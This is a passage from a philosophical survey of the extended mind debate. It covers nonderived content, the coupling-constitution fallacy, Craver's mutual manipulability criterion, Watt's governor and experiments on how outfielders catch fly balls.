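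However, the comparison with cars does not quite fit. An image of a car represents a car, while an image of Euler circles represents circles and also, for the person using it, a relation between classes. Someone can decide that an imagined circle will stand for dogs. The circle then gets that meaning from the thinker's decision, which looks like a case of derived content inside the head. This only partly helps Clark, because the decision itself has content that nobody else gave it, so the whole process would still involve some nonderived content.

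Justin Fisher raised the related difficulty that the content of a memory seems to derive from the content of an earlier perception, and what we can imagine seems to derive from what we have perceived. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, replies that "derived" here means "conventional", and that no part of the brain sets up conventions for another part. Suppose people decide that a row of marks on a machine's tape will stand for the number of marks in it. If the machine adds a mark to a row of four, it derives, in one sense, a representation of five. But the new row gets its meaning from the people who made the convention, not from the calculation. Aizawa concedes that one of Fisher's cases needs more work, because the perception that one thing is on another may depend for its content on perceptions of the two things.

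This reply narrows the condition and makes it easier to meet, since the original definition excluded dependence on any earlier content, conventional or not. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, cites Dennett's example of robots whose internal states may have a meaning for them that their builders do not know. No convention would have fixed that meaning. The same might be true of some states of a language model.

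In *Attacking The Bounds of Cognition* (2006), Richard Menary defended the view that internal and external processes can be integrated into a single cognitive whole. He later charged that Adams and Aizawa have no criterion for cognitive representation and no theory of what determines its content. He also argued that the difference between derived and nonderived representations does not matter for cognition because, by Adams and Aizawa's own admission, the two differ only in how they get their content.

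Aizawa acknowledges that he and Adams endorse no theory of content, though they mention several and have published criticisms of two. He thinks their argument doesn't need one. This seems right for ordinary notebooks, because we can tell that ink has its meaning by convention without knowing how neurons come to mean anything. But we need a theory for unclear cases such as imagined circles and the inner states of robots, and these are the cases where people most want a mark of the cognitive.

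### Does every part need it?

In 2001 Adams and Aizawa admitted that they did not know to what extent each state in a cognitive process must involve nonderived content. They were thinking that a language of thought might contain something like punctuation, such as brackets that represent nothing themselves but help to organise symbols that do.

Clark thought this admission allowed the notebook to count as part of a cognitive process. When Otto reads the address and sets off, many states in his head have nonderived content, so the process as a whole meets the condition. Adams and Aizawa answered that they had meant to exclude any process with no nonderived content at all. Whether that excludes the notebook depends on how we divide up processes. Otto's looking up the address contains nonderived content if we count it as one process, but what happens on the page contains none if we count it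 as a process by itself.

In a reply to *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Clark describes Martians much like Sprevak's, whose brains store exact images of text for later reading. We would surely count that store as part of their memory, although its text is as conventional as anything in Otto's notebook. More generally, Clark argues that a whole may need a property that its parts can lack. For example, a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but nobody thinks every part of the agent must be able to.

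Piredda agrees that the condition does not exclude extended cognition. Defenders of that view never claimed that notebooks alone could think, and they can accept that every extended process includes some nonderived representations in a brain. So the content condition, at least as Adams and Aizawa state it, is not enough by itself to establish that Otto's notebook is only a tool. They must also argue that the notebook's connection with Otto's brain does not make it part of his thinking.

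### The coupling-constitution fallacy

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Adams and Aizawa have Clark answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They use the joke to criticize the inference that whatever is coupled to a thinker is part of the thinking, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy.

Their example is the junction between a nerve and a muscle, where neurons release chemicals called neurotransmitters that make the muscle contract. The neurons are coupled to the muscle but are not parts of it. Similarly, the release of neurotransmitters is coupled to the process of contraction but is not part of it.

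Adams and Aizawa find a longer version of the fallacy in arguments that a person and a tool together form a cognitive system. Even if the person and tool do form one, cognition need not occur throughout it, just as the volume control in a sound system produces no sound.

Clark answers the joke with one about a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, which thought there was a spiral in front of it because it was coupled to the monkey. The idea that the neuron thinks this is just as absurd, but that gives us no reason to deny that the neuron is part of a system that sees spirals. Clark says that the right sort of coupling, with reliable access and trust, makes a notebook part of a cognitive system, though not cognitive in its own right.

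Piredda goes further, saying that the supposed fallacy is just what defenders of extended cognition believe. Once we stop assuming that a thinker ends at the skin, we have to find the thinker's boundaries by looking at causal connections. For Piredda, a connection counts only if it is reliable and the thinker produces something that comes back as an input and drives further thinking. Gestures seem to work this way, helping the speaker as well as the listener.

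Clark and Piredda don't really dispute that cognition takes more than coupling. But the muscle is an easy case. If we asked instead about raising an arm, we might well count the activity of the neurons as part of the process. As with the thermostat, the answer depends on which process we mean, and Adams and Aizawa use their second condition to try to say what sort of process cognition is.

### Processing of the right kind

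The second condition rests on the view that mature sciences group things by their underlying causes. Francis Bacon listed hot things, including the sun's rays, damp hay, horse dung and vinegar that burns the skin, and looked for what they had in common. According to Adams and Aizawa, these things have no common cause, and physics, chemistry and biology now explain them separately. Adams and Aizawa expect the science of cognition to group things by their underlying causes too.

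For this reason, Adams and Aizawa do not think that doing the same task is enough to make two processes the same cognitive kind. The eye movements of chess grandmasters suggest that they consider very few possible moves, while the strongest programs of 2001 considered millions or billions. Adams and Aizawa concluded that the two processes did not belong to a single cognitive kind.

Adams and Aizawa do not say exactly what makes a process cognitive, but they give examples of regularities that psychologists have found. People remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and they remember more when they group items into chunks. The felt intensity of a stimulus also depends in a regular way on its physical intensity. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any comparable laws cover people together with their photo albums, address books and strings around fingers. Tools can be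 made of anything and work in any number of ways, so there is unlikely to be a science of brains and tools combined.

Adams and Aizawa consider the objection that some sciences group things by an abstract pattern, whatever the causes. Physicists, for example, count both a pendulum and a pair of orbiting stars as oscillators. Clark adds that similar mathematical laws describe the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and avalanches in sandpiles, and he warns against using armchair reasoning to judge what science will find. Adams and Aizawa reply that a new science of this kind is possible, but that nobody has found the regularities it would need.

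Their position is therefore a contingent claim. Adams and Aizawa allow that artificial cells might one day replace the light-sensitive cells in someone's eye and behave just like the originals. If perception begins at the retina, part of that person's cognition would then take place in a tool. Aizawa adds that even a notebook could in principle have nonderived content. But he also says that a theory on which ordinary notebook entries had it would come close to refuting itself, so only limited evidence could change his mind about Otto.

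Adams and Aizawa drew some of their evidence from machines. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* lists DVD players, caller ID systems, personal computers and digital cameras, among other devices that process information. Adams and Aizawa held that these devices process it differently from the brain, and that this difference explained why the brain could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while the devices could not.

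Language models now hold conversations and write essays, phones recognise their owners' faces, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. We can therefore no longer argue that machines lack minds because they cannot do these things. The argument still applies to DVD players, which nobody thought had minds.

The new machines may still work differently from brains. Two systems with different abilities must differ in some way, but two with the same ability may also work very differently. Adams and Aizawa made this point about chess, and they could make it again about conversation or driving. But they would now have to compare the processes directly and say which differences matter. Their remark that tools are too varied for a single science is also somewhat weaker now, because artificial neural networks have proved useful for language, faces and driving. Experiments would have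 to establish whether such networks obey any of the laws that hold for human minds.

Even a long list of differences might not be enough. Piredda objects, much as Wheeler did to Rupert, that Adams and Aizawa confuse what is typical of cognition with what is required for it. Adams and Aizawa agree that memory need not have the usual human short-term limit of a few letters, and say only that such findings should guide us. But unless we know which findings should guide us, we cannot use the second condition to tell whether a machine that talks is thinking, so their argument against machine cognition has to rest mainly on the content condition.

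### Rowlands's alternative

Rowlands accepts that cognition involves representation. Of his four conditions for a cognitive process, the one about representation requires only that the process produce a representational state in a subject. He assumes that this state has nonderived content, although he regards the existence of such content as controversial. He wants to grant his critics everything they could reasonably ask for and still show that cognition can extend beyond the body. Only the state produced in the subject needs nonderived content, and the rest of the process can take place outside the subject.

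His main example is a Peruvian official who keeps records in knotted cords. The official has to remember only the code, instead of memorising each item separately. When he ties and reads knots, he transforms structures that carry information, and their function is to give him back what he would otherwise have forgotten. Reading them produces perceptions and beliefs in him. The official's use of the cords therefore meets every condition except perhaps the last, that the process must belong to the subject.

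Rupert would object that a knot is very different from a memory. Rowlands replies that knots are useful because of this difference. They are stable, and people can handle and rearrange them in ways that have no equivalent in the head. On his view, extended cognition combines different kinds of process to do what neither could do alone, so a difference between them is no objection.

Telescopes and calculators also meet the first three conditions, so a lot depends on what makes a process belong to someone. Rowlands argues that a cognitive process belongs to a subject if it is properly integrated into that subject's psychological life, and he rejects the view that it belongs to them because it happens inside them. He compares this to digestion. He imagines someone whose body makes too little of certain digestive enzymes, so doctors reroute his gut through an external device, or even another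 person's body, that supplies them. The digestion is still his, because it breaks down his food and releases energy into his body. Rowlands suspects that for cognitive processes, belonging to a subject ultimately means being integrated into their conscious life.

Adams and Garrison, in *The Mark of the Cognitive*, object that this is circular. If a subject must already have a psychological life, the mark presupposes what it was meant to explain, but if a subject can be something simpler, the mark may count too much as cognitive. In a later book, Rowlands says "person" here means roughly an organism that can detect changes in its environment and modify its behaviour accordingly. Bacteria, plants and slime moulds can all do that.

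Rowlands has a partial answer. He set out to separate the processes that cognitive scientists study from those they do not, rather than to define cognition in noncognitive terms. He also argues that people who think cognition happens only in the head have just as much trouble explaining ownership. This is a reasonable defence in Otto's case, because everyone agrees that Otto is a subject and disputes only which processes are his. It helps much less with a bacterium or a machine, where we want to know whether there is a subject at all.

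### Acting for reasons

Adams and Garrison propose that a system is cognitive only if it can do things for reasons. Such a system does one thing to achieve another, and it internally represents both the goal and the way of reaching it. The reasons must belong to the individual, but they need not be conscious. Evolution may explain why plants of a certain species turn their leaves to the light, but a plant has no reason of its own for turning them.

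Adams and Garrison give the example of Herbert, a robot built by Rodney Brooks that collected soft-drink cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks considered its behaviour intelligent, but they disagree because Herbert had no concept of a can and no desire to tidy the office. They take the same view of slime mould, which can find the shortest route through a maze to food and adjust its movements to the rhythm of repeated cold spells. They suggest that the physics of oscillators might explain its timing.

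They deny only that a bacterium's chemistry amounts to having a reason. Other things with a chemical explanation could still be cognitive, since reasons presumably have a chemical basis too. They also don't rule out a robot that acts for reasons. But they think content is not enough unless it also helps to explain what the system does.

Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, argues that Adams and Garrison assume without support that cognition requires acting for reasons. They say that bacteria are not cognitive because bacteria do not act for reasons, but this follows only if acting for reasons is necessary for cognition, which is what they need to show. They could start from the intuition that bacteria are not cognitive, but not everyone shares it. For instance, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, look for the mark of the cognitive in how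 efficiently living systems, including single cells, search for solutions to problems.

Elpidorou also presents a possible counterexample. A patient known as DF suffered carbon monoxide poisoning that damaged her ventral stream, a brain pathway needed to recognise objects by sight. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed her a disc with a slot set at various angles. DF could not describe the slot's angle or turn another slot to match it. Yet when they asked her to put a card through the first slot, she did so without particular difficulty.

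DF's wish to cooperate explains why she tried, but not why she turned the card to the right angle. According to Elpidorou, no belief about the angle can explain this either, because she could not form one. Yet her action seems cognitive, because she can refuse to do it or stop halfway, and she learns from her mistakes. One might say that an undamaged pathway in her brain, the dorsal stream, represents the angle. Elpidorou doubts that this would satisfy Adams and Garrison, who require representations that can also be about situations that are not actual.

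Adams and Garrison defended their account in *The Mark of the Cognitive: Reply to Elpidorou* (2014). In any case, DF is less of a problem for them if their condition applies to whole systems. She does many things for reasons, so she counts as a cognitive system whatever we say about the card. But we cannot use a condition on systems to determine which of a system's processes are cognitive. The early stages of vision that Marr described are not anyone's reasons for anything, but psychologists study them as cognition. For the same reason, we cannot determine whether Otto's notebook is part of his thinking just from the fact that he acts for reasons.

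Adams has since stated the requirement in terms of concepts. Sims reports that in 2018 Adams used intentional states with conceptual content to distinguish behaviour produced by cognition from mere responses to stimuli. Sims examines this as a criticism of approaches that look for cognition throughout the living world, and agrees with Adams that intentionality is important. But a state might be about food, in some sense, in a creature that has no concept of food. So even if both agree that cognition requires states that are about something, we can't settle whether bacteria are cognitive until we know what a state has to do to be about anything.

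## Can experiments show what is part of a cognitive process?

Philosophers have argued about content for decades without agreeing on a theory of it, so some have tried to settle cases like Otto's notebook another way. They start with an activity that everyone counts as cognitive, such as remembering an address, and ask what its working parts are. If some of those parts lie outside the head, then cognition extends beyond the head, whatever cognition is. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* (2017), describe this as a turn from the mark of the cognitive to the mark of constitution, a criterion for being part of something rather than just a cause of it.

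Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, argues for this approach because he thinks each side's criterion rests on something the other side can reasonably reject. Adams and Aizawa rely on nonderived content, and Clark and Chalmers rely on sameness of role, though nobody has settled how detailed the match must be. Biologists often work out where a mechanism ends without a definition of cognition, and Kaplan proposes using their method.

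Measuring how strongly things are connected isn't enough to show what is part of a cognitive process. John Haugeland argued that brain, body and world form a single system because they are so densely connected, with tens of millions of nerve pathways linking the brain to the arm and hand. Kaplan replies that a toaster stops working as soon as the current stops, but the generator supplying it is not part of the toasting.

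### Craver's three conditions

The philosopher Carl Craver set out a better criterion in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On his account, something is constitutively relevant to an activity if it is a working part in an explanation of what a whole does in terms of what its parts do. A mouse may digest its breakfast while it finds its way through a maze, but its digestion isn't constitutively relevant to its navigation because it doesn't help explain how the mouse finds its way.

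Craver called his criterion mutual manipulability. It concerns a system S that does something, ψ, and a component X that does something, φ. As Baumgartner and Wilutzky formulate it, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

1. X's φ-ing is a part of S's ψ-ing in space and time.
2. Some possible ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing. This is a bottom-up intervention.
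3. Some possible ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing. This is a top-down intervention.

Craver took the idea of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, an intervention on one thing is ideal if it affects a second thing only through the first. If a doctor tests a headache pill by giving it to patients with coffee, the intervention is not ideal, because the coffee may affect the headache independently of the pill.

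Kaplan illustrates the method with research on touch in monkeys. The activity is telling which of two vibrations on the skin is faster, and the candidate part is the firing of certain neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex, a brain area that handles touch. This firing meets the parthood condition because it happens inside the monkey while the monkey compares the vibrations. For the top-down condition, Kaplan cites work from 1968 in which Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues applied vibrations of 5 to 50 cycles per second to monkeys' skin and found neurons that fired in time with them. For the bottom-up condition, he cites an experiment in which Ranulfo Romo and colleagues (1998) trained monkeys to report which vibration was faster, then replaced one of the vibrations with electrical pulses delivered directly to these neurons. The monkeys compared the pulses with a real vibration just as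 well as they had compared two real vibrations.

The heartbeat also occurs inside the monkey during the task, and stopping the heart would end the comparison. But Kaplan points out that stimulating the heart does not change what an animal perceives in the way that stimulating the neurons does. He therefore classes the heartbeat as a background condition, which the activity needs but which is not one of its working parts.

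The top-down condition doesn't reliably exclude the heart. Craver himself imagined a word-completion test so gruelling that it made people's hearts race. Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton (2018) therefore also required causal specificity, meaning that changing a real part in different ways should change the activity in correspondingly different ways. Different pulses to the neurons give the monkey different frequencies to compare, but no change in heartbeat would make someone complete a word with one ending instead of another.

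### Eyes, fish and notebooks

Kaplan's main case for extended cognition is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues (1995). People used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen, taking blocks from a store in one area and placing them in another. They usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once before picking it up and again before putting it down. They seemed to remember only the colour at first, and to go back for the position when they needed it. Someone relying on memory would have looked once and remembered both.

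Kaplan treats giving people this task as the top-down intervention, since it produced the characteristic eye movements. For the bottom-up intervention, the experimenters asked people to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. People could still copy the pattern, but took about three times as long. Further controls suggested that seeing the blocks less clearly did not fully explain the delay. Kaplan concludes that a defender of extended cognition has objective grounds for counting the eye movements as part of the process.

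Kaplan also applies the criterion to cases that don't involve cognition. A gecko clings to walls with millions of tiny hairs on its feet. Changing the surface changes the gecko's grip, but gripping doesn't change the surface, so he treats the wall as a background condition. Tuna create swirls in the water with their tails and use them to accelerate and turn. The swimming and the swirls affect each other, so he counts the swirls as part of the mechanism. Ocean currents affect the fish but aren't changed by it, so by the same criterion they are background conditions.

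Otto's notebook seems to meet the bottom-up condition, because changing the address would send Otto to a different street. For the top-down condition, Kaplan says that Otto would rewrite entries while doing tasks that require memory. He calls this result provisional because nobody has done the experiment. The result also depends on the task, since writing down a new address changes the notebook but looking up an old one doesn't. There is therefore a stronger case for counting the notebook as part of Otto's learning where the museum is than as part of his remembering it, although Clark and Chalmers were mainly interested in the remembering.

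Kaplan says that the criterion gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't show that something is not a part. But he excludes gravity and the gecko's wall because they fail it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, find the same tension in Craver's book. The criterion can exclude things only if its conditions are also necessary.

### Can we change a whole without changing its parts?

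A conductor cannot make a choir louder without making at least one singer louder. The conductor's gesture affects the singers, and the choir gets louder because they do. The choir's loudness does not cause the singers to sing louder.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky think Craver's top-down condition is impossible to meet. They assume, as is common in this debate, that a cognitive activity can't change unless at least one of its parts changes too. They also assume that the activity is not identical with its parts and doesn't cause changes in them. So anything that changes the activity must also change at least one part by a separate route. An ideal intervention would change the part only by way of the whole, so no intervention on the activity is ideal. If parts must meet the top-down condition, then cognition has no parts, in the brain or outside it.

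Hardly anyone in the debate would accept this, so Baumgartner and Wilutzky consider a weaker criterion. Woodward had by then revised his definition of an intervention, so that intervening on something may also directly change whatever makes it up. Under the revised definition, asking people to copy blocks can count as a proper intervention on the copying, even though it directly affects the brain processes involved.

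But we have to know what is part of the copying before we can interpret the experiment. A defender of extended cognition says that keeping the eyes still changes part of the process directly. A critic says that it changes the eye movements, which then affect a process in the brain, as any outside cause might. Both accept that people took three times as long, and each can describe this result in a way that fits their view.

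Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a further problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the boundary. When a single intervention changes both an activity and its supposed part, the two might be separate effects of that intervention. Similarly, a drop in air pressure brings both a storm and a lower barometer reading, though the barometer isn't part of the storm. An experiment can show that something isn't part of an activity by showing that each can be changed without the other. But if the two always change together, that alone doesn't tell us whether one is part of the other.

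Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that finding the boundary of cognition is "an inherently pragmatic matter", meaning that we have to choose between theories that fit the same data on grounds such as explanatory power and simplicity. The hypothesis that something is a part explains why nobody can separate it from the activity, and predicts that nobody ever will. The hypothesis of separate effects is simpler because it doesn't need the additional relation between part and whole. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to favour the virtue that supports its own view.

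This is less damaging than it sounds. Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and few would take seriously the idea that neural activity and thinking merely happen to run in parallel. The problem affects claims about parts of the brain as much as claims about notebooks, so it favors neither side. A more serious problem is that we can't apply the weaker criterion without first deciding where the process ends, which is what Kaplan hoped to find out.

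### Parts as links in a causal chain

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) responded by changing the criterion. It describes an activity by its starting conditions and its result, and looks for parts in the causal chain between the two. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the copying task. The task starts with the instructions, the arrangement of blocks and a signal to begin, and the result is how well people do. An experimenter can start the task and watch the eyes, or keep the eyes still and see what happens to the result. Both are ordinary tests of cause and effect, so neither requires intervening on the activity as a whole.

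Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes being a part a kind of causation, though Craver originally wanted to distinguish the two. They also note that the new test gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it can never show that something outside the body is not a part. Adams and Aizawa could add that the test risks the coupling-constitution fallacy. They already accept that Otto's notebook plays a causal role in his thinking, and deny only that this makes it part of his thinking.

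Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that makes use of the original difficulty. They propose that a thing's working parts are the members of a smallest set of its parts such that nothing can change the whole without changing at least one of them. Investigators can test a proposed set by looking for new ways of changing the whole, though no finite number of experiments would prove that the set is right. But the theory keeps the parthood condition, so investigators still need some prior idea of where the activity takes place.

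Another response is that a cause of a process can sometimes also be part of it. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that mutual manipulability is inadequate if we take it to identify a dependence between a whole and its parts at a single moment. He prefers to understand it as continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things keep affecting each other as a process unfolds. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs constantly adjust to each other. Kirchhoff holds that causes in such systems can, in the right circumstances, also be constituents.

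This view needs an account of how parts make up something over time. Kirchhoff (2013), in *Extended cognition and the causal-constitutive fallacy*, had already proposed one for cognitive processes spread across people and things, and *Diachronic Constitution* develops the idea further. Such an account suits processes better than one that relates a whole to its parts at a single instant. When two people carry a sofa, what each does at one step affects what the other does at the next, yet both people's movements are clearly part of the carrying.

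However, much depends on what the right circumstances are. In Adams and Aizawa's thermostat example, the metal strip and the air also keep affecting each other, yet the air isn't part of the bending. Kirchhoff's account also seems to fit the copying task better than it fits Otto's notebook. The eyes and the brain continuously affect each other during the task, but the notebook doesn't respond to Otto while he reads it.

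### Which parts are cognitive?

In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020), Krickel defends the parthood condition, which Kaplan had left out. Two things can affect each other without either being part of the other, as when tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired. Krickel argues that we can assume the eye movements are parts of the copying without deciding the dispute in advance. Parthood in this sense requires only that the eye movements happen within the same region of space and time as the copying, and digestion in the mouse also meets this requirement.

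This is a good reply if the activity is copying, since a whole person does that, but it is less convincing for remembering, because critics deny that remembering extends beyond the brain.

But choosing copying as the activity creates another problem, which Krickel calls the challenge of trivial extendedness. People move the blocks with their arms. If experimenters held their arms still, the copying would stop, and if the pattern changed, the arm movements would change too. The arms are therefore working parts of the copying, just as lips are of speaking and legs are of finding one's way to a museum. Nobody thinks this shows that cognition extends into the arms, lips or legs.

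Causal specificity doesn't help here, because moving someone's arm slightly differently would put the block in a slightly different place. Psychologists who study block copying are usually interested in a more general capacity that they could test in many other ways, such as working memory, which is roughly the ability to recall information shortly after receiving it. Krickel therefore adds that a part is cognitive only if it is behaviour-unspecific, meaning that it is a working part however experimenters present the information and have people respond.

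Arm movements fail this test because people could say where each block should go and let a computer move it. Krickel leaves open whether eye movements pass, since nobody seems to have tested whether blindfolded people can copy such patterns by touch. Gillett and colleagues think eye movements plausibly pass. But people can hear a telephone number and repeat it with their eyes shut, so eye movements seem unlikely to be necessary for working memory in general.

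Krickel considers gestures a more promising example. People gesture on the telephone and in the dark, gesture more when a problem is difficult, and do worse at some problems when they are not allowed to gesture. Gestures may therefore be part of the cognitive process of solving spatial problems. To establish this, researchers would have to show that gestures play a role in every way of testing the ability to solve such problems. Krickel accepts that the same standard applies to any region of the brain.

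That standard may be too strict. Suppose one brain area helps people remember colours and another helps them remember sounds. Neither would be at work in every test of working memory, so neither would count as a cognitive part of it, though both seem to be what psychologists are looking for. We could avoid this by treating memory for colours and memory for sounds as separate capacities. But then a defender of extended cognition could treat copying by sight as a separate capacity too, and the eye movements might meet the standard after all. Krickel's condition is useful once we have agreed on a list of cognitive capacities, but we can't use it to draw up the list.

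### Rupert's integrated system

Rupert starts with the cognitive system rather than a single task. In *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (2009), he proposes that a process is cognitive if mechanisms belonging to a persisting, integrated set carry it out. These mechanisms work together in different combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Vision, attention and memory, for instance, work together when a person reads, cooks or looks for a lost key.

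A pencil borrowed for one calculation doesn't belong to such a set, even if it passes Craver's test during that calculation. Rupert thinks that the sets we actually find lie within the organism, although his test doesn't require this. His approach also deals well with the brain areas for colours and sounds, since each can belong to the system without contributing to every task.

Otto's notebook is a harder case. He has had it for years, and it helps him in many situations, together with his eyes, his language and his plans. Rupert can reply that the notebook only supplies stored facts, and that it doesn't combine with Otto's other abilities in the varied ways that his brain's mechanisms do. This makes integration a matter of degree, and someone would have to say how much is enough.

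The two tests can give different answers because Craver's conditions concern what is at work in a particular activity, while Rupert's concern what belongs to the thinker who carries it out. Something might be a working part of one episode of problem-solving without being a lasting part of anyone's mind. But Rupert also needs a prior idea of which behaviour is intelligent. Without one, the organs that keep an animal's temperature steady might count as a cognitive system of their own.

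### Beyond finding the parts

The mutual manipulability test applies to swimming as well as to remembering, so passing it can't make something cognitive. Biologists could use it to show that receptor methylation is part of how *E. coli* finds food, but people would still disagree about whether the bacterium thinks. Likewise, researchers can change a language model's activations and see how its answers change. This shows how the model produces its answers, but not whether producing them is a cognitive process.

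Experiments of this kind might still change our view of what the cognitive processes are. If remembering faces and remembering routes turned out to share no working parts, psychologists might stop treating them as a single capacity. If an activity we had classed as a reflex turned out to share most of its working parts with planning, we might have reason to reclassify it. But we could draw such conclusions only by comparison with cases we already accept.

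The experiments can also show that a supposed representation affects what an animal does. In Romo's monkeys, the firing of certain neurons varied with the frequency of a vibration and guided the monkeys' choices. If cognition requires representation, it matters whether the firing stood for the frequency or was only a link between the skin and the response. Craver's conditions could be met in either case.

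## Can there be cognition without representation?

Some philosophers hold that much of cognition consists of perception-action coupling, the continuous loop between sensing and moving. A creature in such a loop responds to things directly, so perhaps nothing inside it has to represent them. These philosophers would welcome a finding that the firing in a monkey's brain only links skin to response.

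### Watt's governor

Tim van Gelder argued for this view in 1995 with the example of a steam engine that drives machinery through a flywheel. The engine speeds up when the steam pressure rises and slows down when the machinery has more work to do, so the throttle valve must be adjusted continually to keep the speed constant. An engineer could build a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it and starts again. The device would need an internal state that stood for the speed, because the later steps use the measurement rather than the flywheel itself.

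James Watt's governor does the job without any such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which two hinged arms hang with heavy balls at their ends. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. When the spindle slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder gave this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

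Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right give the lift from the spinning, the pull of gravity and the drag of friction. Another equation, which differs from engine to engine, gives the change in the engine's speed. This change depends on the valve and therefore on θ. Each equation contains a variable that the other determines, so we have to solve them together.

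When the engine runs steadily, the arms stop moving, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees if the spindle turns once a second, and at about 39 degrees if it turns 0.8 times a second. Anyone who knew the formula could calculate the engine's speed from the arms' angle, so one might say that the angle represents the speed.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. Many things correlate without representing one another, and the angle and speed correlate only while the engine runs steadily. After a sudden change in load, the speed has already changed while the arms are still moving to their new position. The angle and speed also affect each other at the same time, and van Gelder thought this relation too subtle for representation to capture. Above all, the two equations explain everything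 the governor does, and we learn nothing more by calling the angle a representation.

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. Watt added the arms because the speed could not work the valve directly, and the arms put it into a form that could. The delay in their response doesn't count against this, because a thermometer also takes time to respond, and we say it shows the wrong temperature until it does, as we should expect of a representation. Tonneau suggests that the two philosophers were probably using different conceptions of representation. The governor has a representation if any state that carries information and guides what happens next counts as one, but not if a representation must also be able to stand in for something absent, because the arms drop as soon as the flywheel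 stops.

Van Gelder used the governor to show how a cognitive system might work. He didn't claim that the governor itself is cognitive, and it isn't. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) proposes, as an open empirical hypothesis, that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning roughly that we should explain them with equations for how they change over time. Evidence for this has to come from something that people or animals do.

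### Running to catch a ball

A baseball outfielder has to run to where a high ball will land. The fielder could predict the landing place from the early part of the flight, but that would require some inner model of how balls move. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an easier way.

Suppose the fielder is already standing where the ball will come down. If we ignore air resistance and measure heights from eye level, the ball's angle of elevation α obeys a simple rule:

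tan α = gt/(2v)

Here t is the time since the hit and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent grows at a steady rate, so the ball's image seems to climb an imaginary upright screen at constant speed. According to *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics*, the ball will go over the fielder's head if the image speeds up and land in front if it slows down. A fielder who runs backwards when the image speeds up and forwards when it slows down will therefore meet the ball without knowing in advance where it will land. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their running to keep the image's acceleration close to zero.

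Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, describe another strategy of the same kind, in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. Neither strategy involves a prediction. But Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) noted in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* that fielders using either strategy, or prediction, would take similar paths to a successful catch, so we can't tell from ordinary catches which one people use. The researchers had people chase virtual balls and changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The participants were eight men and four women, all experienced players (Los Angeles Times, 2010). They wore headsets and ran freely in a space forty feet square (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010).

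The players ran as they would if cancelling optical acceleration, and the results conflicted with both other theories. Fink and colleagues concluded that vision guides the running continuously, "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Warren told Brown University (2010) that this went against popular theories that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

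A more recent experiment complicates this. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested 12 people in virtual reality and analysed the results of 11. A virtual football flew towards them from 40 metres away under normal gravity, or under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Aguado and López-Moliner compared the acceleration rule with a model that keeps predicting when and where the ball will land. At the start of the flight, its estimate of the time remaining is:

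T = 2sγ̇/(gθ)

In this formula s is the ball's diameter, θ is now its apparent size and γ̇ is the rate at which its angle of elevation grows. Dividing s by θ gives the distance, and multiplying that distance by γ̇ gives the ball's upward speed u. A ball that goes up at speed u comes back down after 2u/g, so the model needs a value for gravity, unlike the acceleration rule.

The predictive model matched how participants' paths changed under stronger gravity, but the acceleration rule did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model fitted best with a mixture of about 81 per cent simulated gravity and 19 per cent Earth's. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye height. In these judgements they seemed to rely more on Earth's gravity, and they overestimated the remaining time when gravity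 was strong.

These results mean that the outfielder is no longer a clear case of skilled action without prediction, though they don't simply overturn the earlier results. Under normal gravity, the predictive model and the acceleration rule give almost the same paths. Fielders' responses to mid-flight changes count most strongly against the view that a fielder predicts the landing place once and runs to it, since a fielder who kept revising the prediction would also respond to those changes.

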